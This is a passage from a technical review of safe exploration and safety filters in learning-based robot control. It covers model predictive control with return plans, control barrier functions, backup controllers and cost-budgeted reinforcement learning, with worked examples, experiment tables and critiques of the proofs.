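Koller and colleagues prove by induction that this keeps the machine safe. The machine starts in the safe set, with a stored plan that repeats the backup policy T times. Suppose that at some later time the stored plan leads through the ellipsoids R₁, …, R_T, and that R_T lies in the safe set. After one action the state is in R₁. If the optimiser finds a new feasible plan, that plan also ends in the safe set. If it finds none, the rest of the old plan leads through R₂, …, R_T into the safe set, where the backup policy takes over. The machine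 therefore has a safe plan at every step, even if the optimiser never succeeds again.

Koller and colleagues, too, assume intervals that hold jointly over the whole operating time. New measurements therefore do not invalidate the old plan, and the risk does not accumulate from step to step.

The 2019 version relaxes the condition on the safe set. A system that starts in the set and follows the backup policy may leave the set temporarily, as long as it never violates the constraints.

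### Exploration with a pendulum and a cart

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum with the same mass and length as before, starting with 25 measurements from inside the safe set. In one test, they could reset the pendulum to any state from which there was a feasible plan back to the safe set. In the other, it ran for 200 steps without a reset, so it had to move to each informative state.

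In both tests, exploration gathered the most information with a horizon of four steps. With a horizon of one, the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe set, and exploration soon yielded little new information. With five, the predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that exploration became too cautious. In the test without resets, a horizon of three gathered about as much information as four over the first 50 steps, but less by step 200.

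SafeMPC also explored the pendulum better when it computed two plans that shared their first action, except at a horizon of one. One plan pursued the objective using a less cautious prediction, and the other guaranteed that the pendulum could return. Koller and colleagues prefer this to choosing the best action and then replacing it with the nearest safe one. In their example, a machine at 0 can move to −1, stay, or move to 1. The lowest cost is at −1, which is unsafe, and the nearest safe action is to stay, so the machine never moves to 1, the best safe state.

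They tested the two plans on a cart that had to carry an upright pole 4.6 units along a rail and stop 0.4 units before the end. SafeMPC used a two-step return plan. The comparison controller had no return plan and enforced the constraints only approximately, as probabilities. Each failure rate covers 48 attempts, from eight episodes repeated six times.

| Steps in the performance plan | Failures without return plan | Failures with return plan | Final cost without return plan | Final cost with return plan |
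|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

A 15-step return plan prevented all failures and raised the cost only slightly. A five-step plan kept the cart safe but apparently prevented it from making progress. A cart that never moved would have a cost of about 1,080, if the table leaves out a factor of 0.1 that appears in the printed cost formula. The costs include only successful attempts, which makes the controller that often failed look better than it was. Zero failures in 48 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%.

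These experiments used β = 2, so the theorem does not cover them. For the pendulum, Koller and colleagues derived the safe set from the true region of attraction, which an engineer would not know. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) evaluates a faster approximation of the Gaussian process using SafeMPC and the exploration tests with and without resets.

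### Cautious, optimistic and returnable states

SafeMPC guarantees safety, but not that the machine will ever finish exploring. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) proves both for a machine whose dynamics are known exactly but whose surroundings are not. A state x is safe if q(x) ≥ 0, where q is an unknown function. For a car among obstacles, q depends on the car's position and is negative inside an obstacle. The car can measure q only at its current position, and the measurements are noisy.

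A Gaussian process provides a lower bound low(x) and an upper bound high(x) for q(x). The cautious set contains all states with low(x) ≥ 0, which are safe if the bounds hold. The optimistic set contains all states with high(x) ≥ ε, where ε is the accuracy the engineer wants. With ε = 0.1, a state with bounds 0.1 and 0.5 belongs to both sets. A state with bounds −0.2 and 0.3 is only in the optimistic set, and one with −0.5 and 0.05 is in neither.

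The cautious set does not account for how the car moves. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If it is on a narrow road and the known free space ends 8 metres ahead, its position is safe but it cannot stop in time. Prajapat and colleagues therefore define the reachable-and-returnable set. A state belongs to this set if some trajectory of duration T starts in a known safe set, passes through the state, ends in the safe set again, and stays in the cautious set throughout. Replacing the cautious set with the optimistic one gives all the states that might still turn out to be reachable and returnable.

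The safe set must lie in the cautious set and be control invariant. It may grow but not shrink, and the car must be able to travel safely between any two states in the set in limited time. The reachable-and-returnable set is then control invariant too, because it contains every state on a return trip, and the car can remain in the safe set after the trip.

### Why exploration ends after finitely many measurements

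To explore, the car goes to any state in the reachable-and-returnable cautious set where the width w = high − low is at least ε, measures q there and returns. It repeats this until no such state is left.

As in the 2017 proof, the information capacity γₙ limits the total information from all measurements. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise and σ that of the prediction before a measurement. The measurement then provides ½ ln(1 + σ²/s²) of information, and the width is at most 2βσ. If the prior standard deviation is at most 1, it follows that

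w² ≤ C β² · ½ ln(1 + σ²/s²), with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/s²).

Adding this up over n measurements, each with a width of at least ε, gives

n ε² ≤ C β² γₙ.

If β²γₙ grows more slowly than n, this inequality fails once n is large enough, so exploration must have ended by then. As in the 2017 theorem, whether β²γₙ grows slowly enough depends on the kernel.

The 2017 bound included the number of grid pairs because its proof restarted the count of measurements each time the safe set grew. Prajapat and colleagues count all measurements together, since each measurement at a wide interval uses up part of the available information whether or not the safe set has grown since the last one. Their bound therefore needs no grid, and computing with a finer grid does not increase it.

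For s = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 173 β²γ measurements. With the earlier values B = 1 and δ = 0.05 and an assumed capacity of 10, this is about 10,800, compared with more than 200 million in the earlier example for the 2017 theorem. Even 10,800 is pessimistic, because each measurement provides at least 0.0197 nats with these values, so about 510 measurements use up the total of 10 nats.

The rule also suits a moving machine because the machine can measure at any sufficiently uncertain state. If a car always had to measure where the interval is widest, it could have to drive back and forth across the map.

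### When the car has explored everything it can

Prajapat and colleagues prove that exploration cannot end while large safe areas remain unexplored. Suppose it has ended, but some return trip through the optimistic set leaves the reachable-and-returnable cautious set. Where the trip leaves, it meets the edge of the cautious set, so low = 0. Because the trip stays in the optimistic set, high is at least ε there. The width at this point is then at least ε, so exploration would not have ended.

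The proof assumes that the car can get arbitrarily close to the edge of the cautious set and still return, unless the time limit or a known constraint stops it first. A pendulum that can turn in only one direction violates this assumption, because it must move closer to an obstacle to learn about it and can't turn back afterwards. Prajapat and colleagues show that locally controllable systems, which can make small movements in every direction through suitable manoeuvres, satisfy the assumption if their inputs are unlimited. They suggest treating limited inputs as additional state variables.

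The result also depends on the duration T. A place that takes longer than T to visit and return from remains unexplored unless the safe set grows towards it.

### Three ways to explore faster

Full exploration is wasteful if the car only has to reach a goal. In Prajapat and colleagues' method, the car therefore picks the best resting place in the optimistic set and takes measurements near it. If a measurement rules that place out, the car picks another. It stops exploring once the best certified resting place is at least as good as the best one in the optimistic set.

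The SageMPC algorithm also avoids unnecessary return trips. After each measurement, the car plans a new trip from its current position and keeps the old return path as a backup. It goes back only if it can't find another informative place from there. By the same induction as for SafeMPC, a return path always exists because the cautious set never shrinks.

The third improvement uses a known Lipschitz constant for q to extend the cautious set, much as LoSBO extends its set of safe settings. The car then needs to measure only in the added strip, where the Gaussian process alone is too uncertain to certify safety.

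Prajapat and colleagues compared the variants on a simulated unicycle robot, whose state consists of two position coordinates, speed, heading and turning rate. They ran each variant four times in each of ten random environments. The safe set was a single resting state at the start, and each trip could last up to one second, divided into 80 steps.

| Variant | Exploring the whole area | Driving to a goal |
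|---|---|---|
| Return after every measurement | slowest | slowest |
| Plan again on the spot (SageMPC) | faster | faster |
| SageMPC with Lipschitz constant | fastest | fastest, but measuring only in the strip helps little |

All variants explored the full area without entering an unsafe state. Measuring only in the strip helps less when the car is heading to a goal, because it then already measures mostly near the edge. The comparison shows the gains only in plots, without a speed-up factor. The third variant used the true Lipschitz constant.

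### The car among obstacles

The main demonstration uses a simulated car that cannot turn on the spot, so it has to plan curved paths. Its safe set contains every position in the cautious set where the car can stand still. To return to the safe set, the car only has to brake within known free space, so a horizon of 25 steps was enough.

In a cluttered environment, the car reached the goal. In a second environment, a large obstacle blocked the way, and the car had to explore almost the entire area to get around it, taking 146 measurements. In a third, the goal was unsafe, and the car stopped at the best place it could reach, without exploring the whole area. The car didn't hit an obstacle in any of the three environments.

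One iteration of the optimiser took 9.8 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor, and each plan used at most 20 iterations. The longest computation took 259 milliseconds, in the environment with the large obstacle, where the data set was largest. A real car at 5 m/s would travel 1.3 metres in that time. It would have to follow its stored return path during the computation, and start the new plan from its predicted position when the computation finished.

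The car had no collisions in the experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee this result. Prajapat and colleagues set β to 3, and their formulas multiply the standard deviation by the square root of β, so the bounds lie only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean. They also drew the obstacle functions at random from a Gaussian process, and such functions almost never have the finite norm that the theorem requires.

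### Coming back without settling down

A car that can always return is guaranteed to be able to stop safely within a limited time, wherever that may be. This guarantee does not need a region of attraction. The car can stop at many places, and each is an equilibrium once the car stands still. If something pushes the car a metre to the side, it can stay there, and nothing draws it back.

A region of attraction is defined for one policy and one equilibrium, and convergence may take infinitely long. The reachable-and-returnable set allows a different plan for every state, so it can include states from which a simple policy would fail, as the scalar example showed. SafeMPC with an invariant safe set likewise guarantees only that the machine stays within its constraints. In the pendulum experiment, the backup policy would also bring the pendulum to rest, but only because the safe set lay inside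 that policy's region of attraction.

### When the dynamics are uncertain too

The car can return along its planned path because its model is exact. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) points out that exact models are rarely available, so its method plans with bounds on the model error and updates the model during operation. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* starts from a known linear model that can be stabilised and learns the nonlinear remainder.

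With uncertain dynamics, the machine may miss the state it wanted to measure, so the counting argument no longer applies directly. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a plan that brings the machine back safely under every model consistent with the data and leads to an informative state under at least one of them. If the real path stays close to that model's prediction, the machine takes a measurement near the intended state. If the path deviates by more than a set amount, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the machine has collected data there. The machine learns something in both cases, so exploration again ends after finitely many plans.

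This costs accuracy. If the data guarantee that each exploratory journey finds an uncertainty of at least a, the search for informative states has to use the higher threshold

a + K (1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) (a + e).

Here H is the number of steps in the plan, e is the largest possible disturbance, and L and K are the Lipschitz constants of the closed-loop system and of the model's uncertainty, respectively. With L = 1.2, K = 1, a = 0.01 and no disturbance, the threshold is 0.27 for ten steps and 1.88 for twenty. Disturbances also limit how small a tolerance exploration can achieve, however long it continues.

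The safe set must now be invariant under every plausible model, and the machine can discover only safe policies that it can reach through a continuous series of other safe policies. Prajapat and colleagues demonstrated the method on car racing and on a drone subject to aerodynamic effects. But they assume the constraints are known, so neither of their guarantees covers a car that has uncertain grip on the road and faces unknown obstacles.

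## Backup controllers that keep a learning system in an invariant set

For the car and the SafeMPC pendulum, the controller plans the task and the return to the safe set together. A safety filter separates the two. At every step the learner proposes an action, and the filter passes it on if the machine can still recover afterwards and changes it otherwise. The guarantee comes from the filter, so nobody has to certify the learned policy, which may be a large neural network that changes with every update. This is especially useful for model-free reinforcement learning, since Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee for it.

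### The barrier inequality

A filter needs a test that tells acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Let h be a smooth function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. By Nagumo's theorem from the 1940s, the set is forward invariant exactly when h′ ≥ 0 at every state on the edge, provided the slope of h is not zero there. This test puts no limit on an action until the state has reached the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, extend it to the whole set by requiring

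h′ ≥ −αh.

Here α is a positive number. Ames and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of h on the right-hand side, but the linear form is common, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses it. If every state has a permitted action that satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function.

To see why the inequality gives forward invariance, multiply h by e^(αt). The derivative of the product is e^(αt)(h′ + αh), which the inequality makes non-negative. The product therefore never falls below its starting value h(0), so

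h(t) ≥ e^(−αt) h(0).

If h(0) is non-negative, h stays non-negative and the state never leaves the set. If noise has pushed the state outside, h(0) is negative and the same bound rises towards zero, so the state moves back towards the set.

A Lyapunov function would be a stricter test because it must decrease at every step, so the system could never move outwards. The barrier inequality only limits how fast h may decrease, so the learner can still move around inside the set.

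The filter picks the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal that satisfies the inequality. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. Take a continuous-time version of the earlier scalar system,

x′ = 0.2x + 0.5x³ + u,

with a motor limit of 0.7 in either direction. Full effort again just holds the state at |x| = 1. With h = 1 − x² and α = 1, the filter allows actions up to 0.59 at x = 0.5 and up to −0.44 at x = 0.9. At x = 1 it allows only −0.7. If the learner proposes 0.3, the filter passes this on at 0.5 and changes it to −0.44 at 0.9.

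Suppose the engineer knows only that |x| must stay below 1.2, and chooses h = 1.44 − x². The motor can satisfy the inequality up to about x = 1.07 and is too weak beyond that. But once x passes 1, the motor can no longer keep it below 1.2. This h is not a control barrier function, because it ignores the motor's limits. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) work out where such a filter has a solution for linear dynamics in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For a nonlinear machine with many state variables, finding a valid h is as hard as finding a control invariant set.

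A valid filter can also prevent the machine from finishing its task. If a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round pillar, the filter slows it to a halt in front of the pillar, where it stays. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted equilibria, as well as limit cycles and unbounded trajectories, for controllers that, without a filter, would bring the system to rest.

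### A quadrotor that learned to fly from zero

One way to find the invariant set is to compute the largest one on a grid. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues did this for a real quadrotor in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), extending work they began publishing in 2014. They treat the unknown part of the dynamics as an opponent in a game that can push the system in the worst direction, up to a known bound. For each state x, V(x) is the largest distance from the constraints that the controller can guarantee to keep at all future times, and it is negative if the controller cannot guarantee avoiding a violation. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set that the controller can keep invariant within the constraints. The learner may take any action while V is positive, and when V reaches zero, a safety filter applies the action that raises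 V the most.

The size of the invariant set depends on the bound on unknown forces. Suppose full thrust slows a falling vehicle at 5 m/s² and unknown forces can change this by up to 1.5 m/s². A vehicle falling at 2 m/s then needs 0.57 metres to stop. If flight data reduce the bound to 0.5 m/s², it needs only 0.44 metres, so the learner may fly lower. Fisac and colleagues obtain the bound from a Gaussian process, using its 95% interval at each state separately.

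In their first experiment they kept the bound fixed at 1.5 m/s² and started all the learner's gains at zero. Released in mid-air, the quadrotor went into free fall until it reached the edge of the safe set, where the filter commanded full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor. The filter kept intervening for some time, which slowed learning because data from the filter's actions provide little information about the learner's own policy. The quadrotor never crashed, and after about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb. After 60 seconds it roughly followed a reference that alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres.

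In a second experiment, the computer updated the bound in flight. The first 10 seconds of data gave a bound that was too narrow and a safe set that was too large. A second check prevented an accident by comparing new measurements with the bound and handing control to the safe policy when the bound no longer looked reliable at the current state. The vehicle stayed away from the floor until a model built from 20 seconds of data gave a better safe set.

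In a harder test, a fan on the floor disturbed the air. The quadrotor avoided the disturbed air when it used the second check, but repeatedly hit the ground otherwise. The check used in flight guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at the current state. Fisac and colleagues also derive a guarantee for the whole future, but it requires joint probabilities over many states, which took too long to compute. The experiments involved only two state variables, height and vertical speed, and the grid computation scales as badly as the grid checks described earlier.

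### An invariant set from a simulated return

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) avoid the grid in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. Their method builds on backup control barrier functions, an existing technique whose backup policy combines two controllers. One provably keeps the machine inside a small base set B, and the other steers it when it is outside B. Yun and colleagues use a linear controller for the first and a small sublevel set of a quadratic Lyapunov function for B.

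The larger set C consists of all states from which the backup policy keeps the system within the constraints for a fixed time T and leaves it in B at the end. C is control invariant because, after the system follows the backup policy for a moment, the rest of the path still leads safely into B, where the base controller takes over. SafeMPC's stored plan keeps a machine safe for the same reason.

The steering policy does not have to be good for this argument to hold. The computer checks whether the present state is in C by simulating the backup policy from that state, whereas a Lyapunov certificate requires a proof for the whole region. A poor steering policy fails in many of these simulations, which makes C small, but it cannot put an unsafe state into C.

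In the scalar system, let B be |x| ≤ 0.5 with the base controller u = −0.7x, and let T = 2.

| Steering policy outside B | Edge of C |
|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0.50 |
| u = −0.7x | 0.84 |
| full effort towards zero | 0.97 |

The largest possible edge is 1. Doing nothing adds no states to B, yet even then the guarantee holds.

The filter does not need an explicit formula for C. At each step it simulates the backup policy and calculates how a small change in the present state would change the simulated path. It then picks the action closest to the learner's that satisfies the barrier inequality along the path and at its end. Within C, the backup policy's own action always satisfies this inequality, so the filter cannot run into the conflict with the motor limit. Unlike SafeMPC, the filter does not have to search for a way back, because the backup policy supplies one.

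### Enlarging the set by training the steering policy

Engineers usually design the steering policy by hand, but Yun and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning. The reward is βᴺ if the machine safely reaches B after N steps, and zero if it violates a constraint first. With β = 0.99, the reward is 0.90 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.61 after 50. The policy learns to arrive safely and quickly, so it can reach B within the horizon from more states. In a second phase, they train the task policy with the filter attached as its last layer, so that the policy can adapt to the filter's corrections.

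The method was tested in two simulations with reference paths designed to leave the safe set. A vehicle with three state variables had to follow a wavy path that swings 2.5 metres to either side of the lane's centre while staying within 1.8 metres of it. A quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 metres while staying below a ceiling at 3 metres. Each method was trained ten times, with 1,000 test episodes per training run. The table gives root-mean-square position errors, averaged over the middle half of the results. For the vehicle, these are sideways errors.

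| Method | Lane error | Lane, safe episodes | Loop error | Loop, safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| High penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Filter with explicit barrier function | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Backup filter, hand-designed steering | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Backup filter, learned steering | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

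A safe policy cannot reach zero error here, because even a vehicle that followed the wave perfectly within the lane, and stayed at the lane limit wherever the wave went beyond it, would have a sideways error of about 0.35 metres. The last two rows isolate the effect of learned steering, which roughly halved both errors. In the quadrotor task, the share of relevant states from which the backup policy could recover rose from 60% to 84%, and near the ceiling from 36% to 69%. The explicit barrier function was a weak baseline on the loop because its condition let the filter adjust only the thrust, not the rotation.

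Yun and colleagues also compared C with the largest control invariant set, which they could compute on a grid for the vehicle. With a longer horizon, C covered 98% of that set on the slice they examined, where the speed was 5 m/s. For the quadrotor, training the steering policy took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and training the task policy took almost 13 hours. After training, the filter needed less than a millisecond per decision. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the horizon and at most with the cube of the number of state variables, far more slowly than the computation for a grid.

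The quadrotor policy trained with the filter was not safe in any episode once the filter was removed. A policy trained without the filter was safe in every episode when the filter was attached, but its tracking error was 41 to 45% higher than that of the policy trained with it. Safety therefore depended entirely on having the filter attached, and training with the filter improved performance.

The set C grows because a policy improves, while the certified region of the pendulum algorithms grew because measurements reduced the uncertainty. Yun and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known exactly and learn nothing about them, so the simulated return is only as accurate as the model. In the scalar system, full effort at x = 0.95 gives x′ = −0.08 if the cubic coefficient is 0.5, as the model assumes. If the true coefficient is 0.7, x′ is +0.09, and even full effort cannot bring back a state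 that the simulation placed in C. Yun and colleagues name uncertain dynamics and hardware tests as future work.

### Switching among controllers that share a Lyapunov function

A learner needs no filter if all its options are safe. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) give the learner 81 linear controllers for a simulated quadrotor, and it picks one every 0.1 seconds.

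Switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Suppose that controller A takes a state (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0), and controller B takes it to (0, 2x₁). Either one alone brings every state to zero in two steps. But alternating between them, starting with A, takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), then to (0, 4) and (8, 0), and the state keeps growing without limit.

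Tsai and colleagues therefore require one quadratic function V that falls under all 81 controllers. The state does not jump at a switch, so V does not jump either. Any sequence of choices, including the learner's random choices during exploration, then keeps the state inside a sublevel set of V. In the quadrotor task, the desired position moves, which acts as a disturbance and can make V rise close to the origin. The sublevel set must therefore be large enough for V to fall at its edge and small enough to respect the limits on the tracking error.

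The drawback is that the learner has few controllers to choose from. Its hover error was 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 for a fixed controller from the middle of the list. In a 2 m/s wind, the learner arrived by the deadline in 82% of runs, while the fixed controller did so in all of them.

The proof assumes an exact model, no delay and motors that never reach their limits. It covers only the tracking error, not obstacles or other physical limits outside the error set. Tsai and colleagues also tested learners when these assumptions were violated, and compared the first list of controllers with a second list of 81 stable controllers for which they found no shared quadratic function. Without disturbances, learners with either list were safe in every run. With a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds, the learner with the shared function was still safe in every run, while the other was safe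 in only 2% of runs. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, every policy failed. The second list also contained more aggressive controllers, which tolerate less delay, so the shared function may not fully explain the difference at 60 milliseconds.

### Gathering data from three water tanks

The filter in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* uses a known linear model and a Gaussian process for the rest of the dynamics. It changes a linear controller's action as little as needed to make V, a quadratic Lyapunov function of the linear model, fall fast enough under every error within β standard deviations.

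The filter may relax the condition, for a penalty, so that it always finds an action, but the theorem's guarantee applies only when the filter does not relax it. The printed definition of the invariant set also includes every state in which some action makes V fall. A trajectory can leave such a set, as the strip in the first section showed, so the proof works only for a sublevel set of V that lies entirely inside it.

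The main test is a simulation of three connected water tanks with three valves, in which every level must stay between 45% and 87%. Without the filter, the level in the third tank dipped once to 44.8% on the way to a target of 45.2%. With the filter, every level stayed within the limits during five rounds of data gathering over about 2,000 seconds. Because the unfiltered violation was only 0.2 percentage points, the test is better evidence that the filter can run on a coupled process than that it prevents serious accidents.

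The tank results also depend heavily on the kernel. With the common bell-shaped kernel, intervals meant to contain 95% of the test values for the second tank contained only 54%, whereas with one Matérn kernel they contained 99.9%. The full Gaussian process was also too slow, taking 67 seconds per prediction when the controller must act every second. An approximation with 20 representative points took 0.03 seconds.

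The study reports growth of the certified set only for a simpler system with two state variables, where the number of certified grid states rose by 28% over twelve rounds. In the first three rounds, however, the 95% intervals contained only 37% of the test values, so the early sets were based on intervals that were much too narrow.

In the quadratic program as printed, the term that rewards uncertainty depends on the current state and not on the action, so it cannot affect which action the filter picks. In the two-state example, the informative data come from the choice of target states, which favours states with high predicted value and high uncertainty.

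### A humanoid robot without its filter

A filter needs computing time and an accurate state estimate at every step, and a walking robot may lack both. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a barrier-function filter only during training in simulation, and the finished policy runs without it. The reward also penalizes the policy whenever the filter has to correct it, so the policy learns to propose actions that need no correction.

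They measured the effect of removing the filter on a simple task in which a simulated point robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot succeeded.

| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
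| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone relied on it and, once the filter was removed, did worse than a policy trained without one. The penalty accounts for most of the safety that remained.

In two tests on a real Unitree G1 humanoid with no filter active, the policy trained with both walked around obstacles even when the operator's command led straight into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps. A policy trained without the barrier function stumbled on steps of that height.

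Forward invariance is no longer guaranteed once the filter is removed, because the proof needs the barrier inequality to hold at every state and nothing else enforces it where the trained policy is imperfect. Even with the filter, the proof applies to a simplified model in which the robot's velocity follows the command exactly, and it allows h to fall slightly below zero because the simulation moves in discrete steps. The humanoid's behaviour is evidence that the policy learned to avoid obstacles and stair edges, but such learning does not guarantee safety, and the failure rate in the simpler task was 7.3%.

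## A race car that learns from a cautious starting policy

Simulating a backup policy, as Yun and colleagues do, is reliable only if the model is exact. A real car's tyres slip and its motors respond late, so an engineer can often provide only a policy obtained from a rough simulator or a log of earlier drives. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with such a policy in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, uses neural networks for both the policy and the model, so it needs no grid, and they ran it on a real remote-controlled race car. However, it limits the total amount of unsafe behaviour rather than keeping the car in a certified region.

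The 2017 pendulum learner also started with a safe policy, but that policy was assumed to be safe only near the equilibrium. SOOPER's starting policy, called the prior policy, must be safe for the whole task, though it can be slow.

### A budget for unsafe behaviour

Besides a reward, every step now has a cost c(x, u) that is never negative, such as 1 for each step a robot spends in a hazard zone. The engineer sets a budget d and requires

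J_c = E[c(x₀, u₀) + γ c(x₁, u₁) + γ² c(x₂, u₂) + …] ≤ d,

where E is the average over starting states and noise. The policy should earn as much reward as possible within this limit, a problem known as a constrained Markov decision process. The car learns in episodes and returns to a starting position after each one.

### Two ways to obtain the prior policy

With a simulator, the engineer trains the prior policy under many variants of the dynamics, for example with different pole lengths and motor strengths. Wendl and colleagues use SPiDR, a method that raises the cost wherever the variants predict different next states, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the simulator might be wrong.

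With stored data, the engineer fits a model to recorded transitions and trains the policy in that model. A penalty on reward and cost grows with the model's uncertainty, which keeps the policy close to states that the data cover. In both cases, the engineer wants a policy that stays within the budget under every model compatible with the prior knowledge.

### When the prior policy takes over

SOOPER's model is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task. Their predictions tend to agree where there are many data and diverge elsewhere, so their spread serves as the standard deviation σ. At each step t, the algorithm does the following:

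1. The current policy proposes an action u.
2. A network predicts Q(x, u), the discounted cost of taking this action and following the prior policy from then on. Every predicted step also adds a penalty λσ for the model's uncertainty.
3. The car takes the action if the cost incurred so far plus γᵗ Q(x, u) is less than d. Otherwise it follows the prior policy for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 5, the car has incurred a cost of 1, and the predicted further cost is 2.5 before the penalty, with all costs discounted to the start. If the penalty is 1, the total is 4.5 and the car takes the action. On a less familiar stretch, the penalty might be 2, making the total 5.5, so the prior policy takes over. Once data from later episodes lower the penalty, the car may continue there too.

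The test resembles the one in the pendulum algorithm, which allowed an action if the upper bound on v at the next state was at most c. Here, the prior policy's predicted cost replaces v, and the remaining budget replaces c. But the predicted cost is an average over the noise, so the actual cost can be higher.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

The current policy trains on simulated episodes in the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. An episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would collect from there. If a route earns 20 before the hand-over and the estimate is 30, the route counts as 50. A route that earns 80 without a hand-over is better, so the learner looks for routes that stay within the budget. When Wendl and colleagues removed this early ending, costs stayed high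 on a simulated cart-pole and race car, because the learner got no signal that it had triggered the prior policy.

The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where σ is large. The same uncertainty raises the expected cost, so the cost test limits how far the car may go into the unfamiliar states that earn the bonus. The cart-pole explored too little when the bonus was too small and lost reward when it was too large.

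SafeOpt and the 2017 algorithm measure wherever uncertainty is large, regardless of reward. SOOPER pursues reward while it explores, so Wendl and colleagues can bound its total regret over N episodes by a multiple of Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ is the information capacity after about N log N measurements. This bound guarantees that the average regret per episode approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. The result also assumes that the prior policy's cost is no higher than the optimal policy's from any state. If its cost is higher, SOOPER may converge to the best policy it can reach from the prior policy, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

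### What the safety theorem promises

By the theorem, the expected discounted cost J_c on the true machine is at most d in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. As in the 2017 theorem, this is the probability that the model's error bounds all hold jointly. If they do, the limit applies to the cost averaged over starting states and noise, so the discounted cost of a single drive may exceed d.

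The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward, cost and model uncertainty, and a known bound B on the norm of the dynamics. It also assumes that the prior policy meets the budget under every model considered possible at the start.

Even under these assumptions, the proof has a gap when outcomes are random. Suppose the model is exactly right, the budget is 1, and a manoeuvre has a 10% chance of a crash that incurs a cost of 9 whatever the car does next. Otherwise, the car returns to its previous state without cost. The prior policy avoids the manoeuvre and incurs no cost. Ignoring discounting, the predicted cost of the manoeuvre is 0.9, so the rule allows it. After each attempt without a crash, the accumulated cost is still zero, so the rule allows another. Over up to ten attempts, the chance of a crash is 65% and the expected cost is 5.9.

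The time of the hand-over depends on the noise, but the proof treats it as fixed in advance. With an exact model, one could close this gap by subtracting each action's expected added cost from the budget, whether or not that cost occurs. The first manoeuvre would then use up 0.9 of the budget, and the rule would block the second. The gap matters less for machines with little noise.

The penalty weight λ given by the proof is also too large to use. With four state variables, γ = 0.99, β = 2, noise of 0.1, and both the cost per step and the kernel at most 1, the formula gives λ = 5,940. A model uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the predicted cost, although the true cost can be at most 100. In the experiments, the engineer chooses λ, and the ensemble's spread is used as the measure of uncertainty instead of an interval with a proved β. On the cart-pole, a larger λ kept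 the cost within the budget more reliably and lowered the reward only slightly.

### Why a cost limit does not give forward invariance

Let the cost be 1 for every step outside a chosen region and 0 inside it, with a budget of 5. Suppose 98 of 100 runs, each 200 steps long, never leave the region, and the other two leave after 20 steps and never return. Without discounting, the average cost per run is 2 × 180/100 = 3.6, which meets the budget. The calculation is the same for any region and does not depend on how far outside the two runs go.

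Discounting can even let every run leave the safe region. In the earlier scalar system x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.5x³ + u, with the prior policy u = −0.7x, the state diverges once |x| exceeds 1. If each step with |x| > 1 costs 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted cost of leaving for good at step t is 100 × 0.99ᵗ, which falls from 100 at the start to 4.9 at step 300. SOOPER's rule would forbid leaving at first but permit it after about 300 steps, or five seconds at 60 steps per second.

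A very small budget does limit the risk of leaving early. A run that leaves within 100 steps has a cost of at least 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so if the expected cost is at most 0.01, no more than 2.7% of runs can leave that early. A budget of zero would rule out any departure, but the hand-over rule would then never let the learner act, because no predicted cost is below zero.

Under the Gaussian noise that the theorem assumes, no policy can make a bounded region forward invariant. Each step has some chance of a disturbance large enough to push the state out, so the state eventually leaves with probability one. A limit on expected cost still makes sense under such noise. But it is not enough for tasks such as collision avoidance, where one violation can be catastrophic, as Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*.

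### Five simulated tasks

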